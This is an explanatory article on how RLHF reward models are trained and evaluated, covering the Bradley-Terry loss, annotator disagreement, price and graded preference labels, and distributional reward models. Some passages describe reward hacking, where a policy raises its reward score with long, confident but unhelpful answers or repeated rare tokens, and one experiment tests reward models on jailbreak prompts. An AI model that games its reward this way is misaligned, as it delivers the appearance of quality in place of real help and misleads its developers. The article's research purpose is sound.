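# Reward models for RLHF: preference strength, calibration and generalisation to unseen responses

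## What is a reward model, and how is it trained?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell which of two answers is better. The language model being trained is called the policy. A second model, the reward model, takes a prompt and a response and returns a score meant to reflect human preference. People label a limited number of comparisons between responses, and the reward model learns to predict those labels. It then replaces the human labellers and scores far more responses than they could read.

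RLHF trains the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, including any it scores highly by mistake. The reward model therefore needs to do more than pick the better of two responses. The size of the difference between their scores can also matter, as can how the model scores responses unlike any that the annotators saw.

### From base model to preference pairs

Developers start with a base model, which has learned only to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, gambling legislation and calendar trivia. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue the same next-word training on prompts paired with good answers until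 the model reliably answers questions.

Developers then collect preference data by sampling two or more responses to the same prompt and having annotators mark the one they prefer. Two responses labelled this way form a preference pair. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the standard recipe, annotators ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Pairs that share a prompt are highly correlated, and shuffling them through the dataset made the reward model overfit. Developers therefore usually put all the pairs from one prompt into the same training batch and average their losses.

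The label is relative, so the preferred response may still be wrong, just less wrong than the other. Annotators often grade how strongly they prefer a response, for instance on a five-point scale, but Lambert says the common practice is to record only which response won, which discards how much better it was. He also stresses that the responses should come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because models write differently and the reward model needs to be reliable on the text it will score.

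### A language model that outputs one number

The usual reward model is itself a language model, often a copy of the fine-tuned model from the first step, with one part added. It reads the prompt and the response together. At the last token (the unit of text, roughly a word fragment, that language models process), the network holds a long vector of numbers called the hidden state, which summarises everything it has read. A small linear layer, or "scalar head", multiplies that vector by learned weights and adds up the results to give a single number:

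$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $h$ the final hidden state, and $w$ and $b$ the parameters of the added layer. Training normally adjusts the rest of the network as well. The score covers the whole response and doesn't show how much each sentence contributed. Other designs include generative reward models, which write a judgement before scoring a response or choosing between responses, and implicit reward models, which derive a reward from a language model's probabilities.

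### The Bradley-Terry loss

Annotators supply choices and the model outputs scores, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians developed for ranking items from pairwise contests. It gives each item a positive strength $p$ and assumes that item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Write each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ can be any real number, and divide top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$:

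$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores.

The Bradley-Terry form assumes that the strengths of people's preferences add up. If A scores 1 higher than B, and B scores 1 higher than C, then A must score 2 higher than C. So if people prefer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time, the model predicts that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. Real annotators may not behave like that. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry form a useful approximation that often works well, which seems about right.

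The loss follows from maximum likelihood: choose the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. Call the preferred response $y_c$ and the rejected one $y_r$. Treating the labels as independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product, over all pairs, of $\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without moving the maximum, and flipping the sign turns maximisation into minimisation. The loss for one pair is then

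$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $-(1-\sigma(\Delta))$. For each pair, the size of this gradient equals the model's probability that the rejected response is the preferred one.

| Score difference (preferred minus rejected) | Implied probability of the observed choice | Loss | Size of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
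| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Training strongly corrects the model when it ranks a pair of responses wrongly. It also keeps widening the score gap slightly for pairs the model already ranks correctly, because the gradient never quite reaches zero. Developers commonly train a reward model for only one pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

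### Scores for different prompts share no zero

The loss contains only differences between two responses to the same prompt, and this leaves something undetermined. Take any function $b(x)$ of the prompt alone and add it to every score:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + b(x)$$

If an offset $b(x)$ that depends only on the prompt is added to every reward, the difference for any pair becomes $r(x,y_c)+b(x)-r(x,y_r)-b(x)$. This equals the old difference, so the implied probabilities and the loss stay the same. Two reward models could fit the data equally well while one adds 50 points to every answer about cooking and the other subtracts 50. The architecture and the starting weights will make some offsets more likely than others in practice, but the preference labels do not determine the offset.

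By default, a score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore does not show which response is better. This is a problem only when developers compare responses across prompts. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each, from which five responses are selected for further fine-tuning. One method takes the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Another takes the five highest scores overall, which in this example selects two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth. With a Bradley-Terry reward model, arbitrary offsets between prompts' scores could produce that outcome by themselves.

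### Pairwise accuracy

The usual measure of a reward model is its pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. Random guessing gets 50%. RewardBench, which Lambert identifies as the first benchmark for reward models, measures this accuracy on prompts that each come with a better and a worse response.

Accuracy depends only on the sign of each score difference. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten leaves its accuracy unchanged but turns a predicted preference of 73% into near certainty. A reward model can therefore have high accuracy even if its score differences are far too large or too small, and high accuracy alone does not guarantee a well-aligned policy.

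### Putting the scores to work

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged. Rejection sampling also fine-tunes the policy on the selected responses.

Policy gradient methods change the policy directly. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes that response more likely if it did better than expected and less likely if it did worse. In symbols, the update to the policy's parameters is proportional to

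$$A(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the response, and the advantage $A$ is the score minus some baseline. The three common algorithms differ mainly in the baseline:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an additional model to predict the expected reward, and limits how far one batch of data can move the policy.
- REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) uses the average score of the other responses to the same prompt.
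- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt, divides by the group's standard deviation, and keeps PPO's limit on the size of updates.

The free offset $b(x)$ is the same in every score for a prompt, so it cancels when RLOO and GRPO subtract an average of those scores. It does not affect best-of-n sampling either. In PPO, the value model has to learn it.

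All of these methods search for responses that score highly, and some responses score highly for bad reasons. Developers commonly hold the policy back with a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from its starting point. The name refers to Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In practice the penalty reduces the reward for each sampled response:

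$$r(x,y) - \beta\,\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the new policy is much more likely to produce a response than the old one was, that response needs a correspondingly higher score to offset the penalty. The term in brackets, averaged over the new policy's own responses, equals the divergence. Lambert notes that many developers now turn the penalty off when they train models for reasoning with rewards from automatic checks.

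The penalty is meant to limit reward hacking, also called over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score rises while true quality stalls or falls. Lambert separates this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on fresh examples of the same task. A policy that hacks its reward does get better at the measured task, but the measure doesn't quite capture true quality. Typical results are long, confident but unhelpful answers, or repeated rare tokens that the reward model scores highly. In an experiment Anthropic published in 2022, researchers split a preference dataset in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of them. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other.

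### A recipe from 2026

RLHF no longer dominates the later stages of training as it did in 2023. For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the learned reward model with a rule that checks whether the answer matches the reference or the code passes its tests. Developers still use learned reward models for open-ended writing, which has no such rule.

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) documents a complete recipe from Amazon that takes an open base model with 106 billion parameters through eight stages. Supervised fine-tuning comes first, followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning and code, then on following instructions, then three stages that teach tool use, and finally RLHF. Chang and colleagues chose the order largely by how easily a policy could game each reward. They regard the learned preference reward as the real risk, so they put RLHF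 last to give the policy the least time to exploit it. The paper gives a detailed example of a current recipe, but it doesn't show how common this arrangement is.

The RLHF stage was meant to fix two problems. Responses had grown longer over the earlier stages without becoming more useful, and no earlier stage had explicitly checked the final response for harmful or incoherent content. For the reward, the team took an existing open model with 8 billion parameters, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and collected no new human labels. They first ran it over three public preference datasets:

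| Dataset | Pairs after filtering | Average score, preferred | Average score, rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 | 17.06 | 12.08 | 4.98 |
| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 6.65 |
| HH-RLHF | 75,815 | −4.23 | −8.41 | 4.18 |

The preferred responses in HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations from Anthropic, score on average more than 16 points lower than the rejected responses in Arena Human Preference. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since the HH-RLHF responses are very short, but Bradley-Terry training doesn't require it to. Chang and colleagues therefore warn against using the scores to rank the datasets.

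HelpSteer3 was not the best source of prompts, even though it has the widest average gap between preferred and rejected responses. When the team trained on its prompts, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. They concluded that the reward model could not reliably score responses to such complex requests. They settled on the 75,815 HH-RLHF prompts and ignored that dataset's responses and labels during training. Instead, the policy generated its own responses, the reward model scored them, and GRPO used the scores to update the policy.

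The team also added a length penalty, which lowers the score of over-long responses when the raw score is positive and leaves negative scores unchanged. The penalty therefore depends on where zero falls, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine. Subtracting a large enough constant from every raw score for a prompt would remove the penalty for that prompt without changing the preferences those scores imply.

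The stage raised the results it targeted. On Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark judged by a language model, the win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing, while the other benchmarks monitored during the run moved by at most 1.3 points. The creative writing figure is still below the 60.3% that Chang and colleagues measured for the official GLM-4.5-Air, which its developers trained from the same base model. The gains show better agreement with a second automated judge, which is weaker evidence than a comparison by people would be.

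## What does a binary choice leave out?

The label on a preference pair records only which response won. It omits preference strength, which is how much better the winner is, and the annotator's confidence in the choice. Confidence is separate from strength because an annotator can be certain that one response is slightly better, or can suspect, without being sure, that the other contains a dangerous mistake. The label also omits agreement, which is whether other people would have made the same choice. A Bradley-Terry reward model can represent strength, confidence and agreement only through the difference between the two responses' scores.

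### Different populations behind the same 75%

Suppose annotators choose response A over response B 75% of the time. Each of the three invented populations below would produce that figure. The numbers are how much each person gains from getting A instead of B.

| Population | Gain from A | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone mildly prefers A, but judges so noisily that each person picks B a quarter of the time | 1 for everyone | 1 |
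| Two camps with equally strong views | 10 for 75% of people, −10 for 25% | 5 |
| A mild majority and a strongly opposed minority | 1 for 75% of people, −10 for 25% | −1.75 |

With enough labels from any of these populations, the Bradley-Terry model converges to the same score difference, ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10. In the third population, B is better on average, assuming gains can be compared between people.

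Split populations occur in real preference data. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual annotations behind two public datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compare each pair and mark the winner as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators score each response from 1 to 5, and the team counted a gap of two or more points as a significant preference. Annotators picked opposite winners in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where every preference was slight or tied. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other.

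Most of the disagreement between annotators seems to be a matter of taste. In a small hand-labelled sample of disagreements, response length played a part in 38% of MultiPref cases and 44% of HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) also reports that repeated human annotations often fall into clusters or opposing camps, rather than scattering around an average as they would with simple noise.

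Individual annotators are inconsistent too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measures how much each person's ratings vary within a theme, relative to a random baseline for that person. Most annotators were more consistent than their baseline, but inconsistency varied continuously across annotators, with no distinct group of bad ones to exclude. Some variation within a theme may be reasonable, since two items on the same theme can deserve different ratings.

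### How Bradley-Terry turns choices into sizes

Bradley-Terry infers strength from how often people choose each response. One way to derive it is to suppose that an annotator perceives each response's quality as its true score plus a random error, and picks whichever seems higher. If the errors are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve with one long tail, the chance of choosing A is exactly the logistic function of the score difference. Running the formula backwards gives

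$$r(x,y_A)-r(x,y_B) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the share of choices that favour A. A 90% preference becomes a difference of 2.20, and 99% becomes 4.60.

The inferred difference is therefore measured in units of annotator error, so it is comparable across pairs only if the error has the same spread for every pair, which is often not the case. If the errors are normal instead of Gumbel, the chance of choosing A is $\Phi(d/s)$, where $d$ is the true difference, $s$ is the standard deviation of the combined error and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A true difference of 2 on a confusing pair with $s=3$ gives a 75% preference, and so does a true difference of 0.67 on an easy pair with $s=1$. Bradley-Terry would assign both pairs the same score difference.

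The method also requires data on how often one response is preferred to another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that real datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two responses. A single label can't determine the size of a score difference, since the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. In practice, the model learns the sizes from similar pairs. If answers with a worked example beat comparable answers without one three times in four, the model can learn that a worked example adds about 1.10 to the score. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) likewise point out in *ResponseRank* that without a separate measure of strength, RLHF has to rely entirely on the reward model generalising between comparisons.

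Repeated comparisons can't always show how much better one response is than another. Whitfill and Slocum imagine one pair that differs only by an obvious spelling mistake, and another where one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong advice. Nearly everybody chooses the better response in both cases. If 99% do, the score difference is 4.60 for both pairs, and collecting more labels would only estimate the 99% more precisely.

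In principle, a reward model can reflect disagreement as a smaller score difference if developers train it on every annotator's label and not just the majority's. When Zhang and colleagues tried this on MultiPref, score differences shrank even on pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice. On those pairs, the average implied probability for the winner fell from 79% to 67%. Using small score differences to identify divided pairs did slightly worse than guessing, whether the team had trained on all the labels or only the majority's.

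### Why order alone can select the wrong policy

For a single prompt with known responses, a ranking is enough to pick the best one. Preference strength matters when improving one answer means worsening another. Whitfill and Slocum illustrate this with two candidate models and three prompts. Model A fixes a critical medical error on one prompt, which is worth 100. Model B has better spelling and style on the other two, which is worth 0.2 each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but Model A has the greater total value, by 100 to 0.4.

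Their theorem generalises the example. It states that no algorithm whose data consists only of which response is better on each prompt can always select the most preferred policy from those available. The proof is short:

1. Take two policies that differ on two prompts. The first gives a better answer to prompt 1, and the second gives a better answer to prompt 2.
2. Imagine two developers who agree on which answer is better for every prompt. One cares more about prompt 1 and so prefers the first policy, while the other cares more about prompt 2 and prefers the second.
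3. Both developers produce the same binary dataset, however many comparisons they label.
4. An algorithm that sees only that dataset must return the same policy to both, and one of them gets the wrong one.

The result covers standard RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It also covers methods that use preference strengths but take them from a reward model trained on binary choices.

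Bradley-Terry scores have an arbitrary offset for each prompt. Whitfill and Slocum prove that these offsets don't change the ranking of policies, and neither does multiplying every score by the same positive number. But exaggerating the score differences on cooking questions and not on medical questions could change which policy ranks best.

This worst-case theorem shows that any given algorithm will fail on some set of preferences, but not how often that happens. If one available policy gives the best answer to every prompt, binary labels are enough to find it. Whitfill and Slocum reply that real training does involve trade-offs. In a DPO run they tracked, loss ended higher than it started on 27 of 100 validation examples, although the average loss fell.

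The theorem also assumes that labels always record the better response. Bradley-Terry estimates preference strength from the pattern of errors in the labels, so the theorem alone doesn't refute it. The spelling example and the shortage of repeated comparisons are stronger evidence against it. Annotators could supply the missing information without giving numbers, by saying which of two improvements matters more. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, ranking comparisons by strength in this way is enough to determine the underlying values up to a linear transformation.

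### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum ask annotators to choose the better response and enter the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Dollar amounts can be compared as ratios, whereas a rating of 5 may not be five times as good as a rating of 1. The researchers also tried setting a reference improvement equal to 1 and asking annotators to value other improvements relative to it. The dataset includes both kinds of label.

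Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, supplied over 25,000 judgements, with one labeller per training example. They reported anecdotally that naming a price took 6–10% longer than choosing between responses. Labellers gave a high value, 6.34, to their preference for a full answer about common data structures over a spreadsheet error code, and 0.13 to their preference for the more formal of two accurate definitions of "nuclear family".

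To check whether the prices contained usable information, the researchers trained one model on them and another on binary choices with DPO, then used both to predict prices on held-out examples. The price-trained model's mean squared error was 55.92% lower. That suggests the prices are more than noise, but the test favours the price-trained model because it was trained to minimise squared error in predicting prices. The test also can't show that the prices measure what people care about.

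The payments are hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum reply that experimental economists often find little difference between real and stated payments, citing a 2005 meta-analysis by Murphy and colleagues. If people overstate every price by the same factor, the relative sizes stay the same, but overstating prices only for improvements that sound important would distort them.

They also assume that utility is linear in money, so that a 100-dollar improvement is worth a hundred 1-dollar ones. Their second theorem relies on this assumption. It states that training a reward model on prices for every possible comparison, then maximising its average score, always finds the preferred policy. But people have budgets, and someone who would pay 20 dollars to avoid one bad medical answer might not have 20,000 to avoid a thousand. To account for differences between labellers, the researchers divide each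 person's prices by their standard deviation. This removes the effect of one person naming larger sums than another, but it assumes that everybody's preferences are equally strong overall.

There were only five labellers, and on a small shared set their judgements matched only about 67% of the time. The theorem concerns a single preference, which Whitfill and Slocum interpret as the model developer's, so the labellers are standing in for the developer. The researchers respond to worries about noise by arguing that the prices improve the trained models despite it.

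### Do models trained on prices turn out better?

Whitfill and Slocum tested this with a version of DPO that fits the prices. They chose DPO because it needs less compute than a full RLHF run, so they didn't test a separately trained reward model followed by reinforcement learning.

Their first experiment is the closest to the theorem. Two policies differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which policy they preferred as a whole. The algorithm could choose any mixture of the two, and it succeeded if it put more weight on the preferred one. Across 401 cases, training on prices succeeded 90.3% of the time and training on binary choices 83.3%. Training on binary choices therefore usually favoured the right policy, even in a setting built around trade-offs. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the success rates were 91.7% for prices and 33.3% for binary choices. These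 add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as correct when a labeller was indifferent. The researchers had piloted several designs and expanded this one after seeing promising results, so the gap is more likely to be inflated.

The second experiment replaced people with a reward model that supplied exact score differences. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on those differences reached a 50% higher average reward than one trained only on the winners. It performed better after 2,000 steps than the other did after 14,000, and its advantage was largest on pairs with large differences. This is roughly a best case for strength labels, because these labels have none of the noise in human prices and the same reward model also scored the trained models.

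The third experiment used the human prices with the same training recipe:

| Measure | Binary choices | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated it | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
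| Arena-Hard win rate against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on prices barely changed how many pairs the model judged correctly, but it changed which ones. Accuracy rose on substance and fell on style, as we would expect if training traded small improvements for large ones. The Arena-Hard result is a 55% relative increase but only 2.1 percentage points. The other gains are also modest, and only the first experiment has standard errors.

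The results also depended heavily on how tightly training held the policy to its starting point. With a much looser constraint, the price-weighted figures were 47.2% for binary choices and 75.6% for prices. With a tighter one, they were 22.8% and 28.2%. Prices did better on that measure each time, but the size of the advantage is unclear.

### When annotators apply different criteria

Whitfill and Slocum deliberately leave out the problem of combining different people's preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) address it in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's judgement but that the reward model doesn't receive as input, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions they were following or a passing error.

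They imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are well off and find the information a slight nuisance, losing 1 unit of utility each, while the other 20% gain 10 units each. Including the information produces an average gain of 1.2 units. But users prefer to leave it out in 80% of comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model scores including it 1.39 lower than leaving it out.

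With more than two responses, the scores follow a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each response by its average chance of beating the others:

$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible responses and $p(a,b)$ is the share of annotators who prefer $a$ to $b$. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this assuming unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each response any score. This holds because Bradley-Terry training adjusts the scores until each response's predicted average win rate matches its observed one, and a higher win rate requires a higher score.

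If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, the scores still rank responses by their average value to people. If the variation differs between responses, the ranking can be wrong, sometimes even when the majority prefers the response with the higher average value in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the correct ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. This obstacle is similar to the one in Whitfill and Slocum's theorem, but it involves people rather than prompts.

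A reward model should not necessarily add up everyone's strength of feeling. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Under the Borda count, annotators can also sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their choices.

### Predicting a range of scores

They propose having the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each response. One version outputs a mean and a variance; another assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible scores. A wide distribution indicates that hidden context matters a lot for that response. Unlike uncertainty due to limited data, this spread remains however many labels the developers collect.

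The test used HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged half the pairs on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. The reward models weren't given the criterion used for each pair. In the mean-and-variance version, the responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on the helpfulness data alone and 77% when it was trained on the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% when it was trained on both. The lower figure for the combined data revealed the mixture of criteria.

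They then gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a chatbot's safety training. Each pair contained one safe response and one harmful one.

| Reward model | Training criteria | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
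| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by low quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of scores, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed set of scores, ranked by low quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The low quantile is the score that a response has a 99% chance of exceeding, so ranking by it penalises responses that divide opinion. All the benefit came from that penalty, and ranking by the mean did worse than ranking by an ordinary single score. The penalty isn't always desirable. In the Pell Grant example, the low quantile for including the information is −1. If everyone would score a response without it at zero, a chatbot that ranks by the low quantile would leave it out. The experiment measured only how the reward models ranked responses and didn't train a policy with those models.

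Later work found the mean-and-variance version fairly weak on ordinary disagreements. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on MultiPref, it scored 0.549 at finding divided pairs, where guessing scores 0.5. Its pairwise accuracy was 53.3%, against about 65% for Bradley-Terry models. Zhang and colleagues' own version also learns from ties and from the distinction between slight and significant preferences, and it allows for people judging similar responses similarly. It scored 0.615 at finding divided pairs, with an accuracy of 66.4%, so recording preference strength helped to detect disagreement, though the score is still not very good.

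Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that doubling the mean and standard deviation of every response's reward leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons can't determine the size of either. They add two rough labels per response, which record whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. If the bars are at −1 and 1, and a response has an 84% chance of clearing the low bar and a 50% chance of clearing the high one, a normal distribution for its reward must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 2.

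These labels raised the RewardBench accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%, depending on the source of the labels. But an ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored 59.3% on a second benchmark, PPE-P, while a version with labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2%. Fang and colleagues took the labels from existing reward models and large language models, so some of the improvement may be knowledge copied from those systems.

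A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it describes two opposed camps poorly. *Diffusion Reward Models* allows several peaks, and it predicts them more often on examples where people disagree more. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains a small set of reward models, each with a consistent point of view, without data on which annotator gave which label. Developers can then use each reward model to train a separate policy, but they have to decide who gets which policy.

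## How can a reward model learn preference strength?

Developers can ask annotators how much better the winning response is, or infer it from other evidence, such as how quickly annotators decided. The prices that Whitfill and Slocum collected are one direct label. More commonly, annotators add a grade, such as "slightly better" or "much better", to an ordinary choice.

### Four losses for graded labels

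For *Llama 2* (2023), a family of open models from Meta, annotators marked the response they chose as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. The developers converted each grade into a margin $m$ and subtracted it from the score difference inside the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$$

With a margin of $m$, a score difference of $m$ gives a loss of 0.69, the same as a difference of zero gives without a margin. The model therefore has to score the two responses further apart to reach the same loss when annotators strongly preferred one. The team tried a small set of margins (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, from the strongest preference to the weakest) and a large set (3, 2, 1 and 0).

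Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved the grade outside the logarithm, so that it became a weight:

$$L = -m \log \sigma(\Delta)$$

Here $m$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Training on a "much better" pair with this loss is like training on the same pair three times. They call it the scaled Bradley-Terry loss but still call $m$ the margin. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) tests a version called "DPO-margin-gt-scaled". Because "margin" in a method's name can mean either loss, and the two behave quite differently, readers need to check the formula.

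Soft labels replace the all-or-nothing label with a target probability $q$ that the chosen response is better:

$$L = -q \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-q) \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

A developer might set the target probability $q$ to 0.6 for "slightly better" and 0.95 for "much better", or use the share of annotators who chose the preferred response. The negative gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference $\Delta$ is $q - \sigma(\Delta)$, so training narrows the difference when $\sigma(\Delta)$ exceeds $q$. Label smoothing, a related technique, uses the same $q$ for every pair, which discourages overconfidence but adds no information about preference strength.

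In regression, annotators rate each response separately, and the model learns to predict the rating by minimising the squared error. The difference between two predicted ratings then serves as the preference strength. Ratings also fix the zero point that Bradley-Terry leaves free. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that their regression models' scores usually stayed within the 0 to 4 range of the ratings, while their best Bradley-Terry model produced scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench. But ratings are coarse. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

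### Where noisy labels lead each loss

When the model already ranks a pair correctly with a score difference of 1, the plain loss pushes the scores further apart with a gradient of 0.27. Adding a margin of 1 raises the gradient to 0.50, while multiplying the loss by 3 instead raises it to 0.81. These figures don't show where training would stop.

To find that out, suppose many annotators compare A and B, a share $p$ of them choose A, and $d$ is A's score minus B's. The average plain loss is

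$$-p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-d)$$

As before, the optimum is $d = \ln(p/(1-p))$, or 1.10 if 75% choose A. Multiplying both terms by the same weight scales the whole loss, so it doesn't change the optimum.

The optimum moves only if the two sides carry different weights. If votes for A have weight $w_A$ and votes for B have weight $w_B$, it becomes

$$d = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln\frac{w_A}{w_B}$$

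Suppose 75% of annotators call A slightly better and 25% call B much better. If the loss gives these labels weights of 1 and 3, the two groups count equally and the responses get equal scores. The weighted loss can therefore account for how strongly a minority disagrees, which the plain loss can't.

With a margin of $m$ on both sides, the average loss is

$$-p \log \sigma(d-m) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-d-m)$$

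and the derivative is zero when $p\,\sigma(m-d) = (1-p)\,\sigma(m+d)$. For a 75% preference, a margin of 1 moves the optimum from 1.10 to 1.78, which implies a preference of 86%. A margin of 3 moves it to 3.70, which implies 98%. No single score difference can give each side a gap of $m$ in its own favour, so the optimum shifts towards the majority. Even a 55% majority ends up with an implied preference of 83% if everyone on both sides says "much better" and the margin is 3.

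With soft labels, the optimum is the plain optimum with $p$ replaced by the average target for A. The last row of the table uses a target of 0.9 for whichever response the annotator chose.

| Loss | Push if the annotator chose A and $d=1$ | Optimum if 75% choose A | Optimum if everyone chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.27 | 1.10 | Infinite |
| Margin of 1 | 0.50 | 1.78 | Infinite |
| Weight of 3 | 0.81 | 1.10 | Infinite |
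| Soft label of 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 2.20 |

If annotators are unanimous, margins and weights affect how fast the reward gap between two responses grows but don't set its final size. Developers stop training while the gap is still finite, so pairs with a stronger preference may still end up with larger gaps. Soft labels and regression do set a final size, which for regression is the difference between the two responses' average ratings. With either method, the developer still has to decide what number "much better" stands for.

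### How much graded labels helped

In *Llama 2*, margins made little difference to the helpfulness reward model's pairwise accuracy:

| Annotators' grade | No margin | Small margins | Large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
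| Average | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The largest gain was 1.6 points, on the pairs with the clearest winners. Margins also pushed the scores towards two extremes, and larger margins had a stronger effect. As derived above, a margin raises the optimum beyond what the annotators' choices support, which is one reason to expect more extreme scores. The appendix recommends more work on calibration, because PPO and similar algorithms can be sensitive to changes in the distribution of rewards.

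Grades also became less informative as the policy improved, because annotators put a growing share of pairs in the weakest category. The margin for that category is zero, which leaves only the standard loss.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared the losses on a single dataset. Three to five annotators judged most pairs, using both ratings and graded preferences. The team averaged the three most similar preference judgements for each pair, then dropped pairs where the three still differed too much or the average rounded to zero, leaving 7,118 pairs. Agreement, on a measure where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 for the raw preferences to 0.878. Because these labels are unusually clean, the comparison gives little evidence of how well the losses work when annotators disagree.

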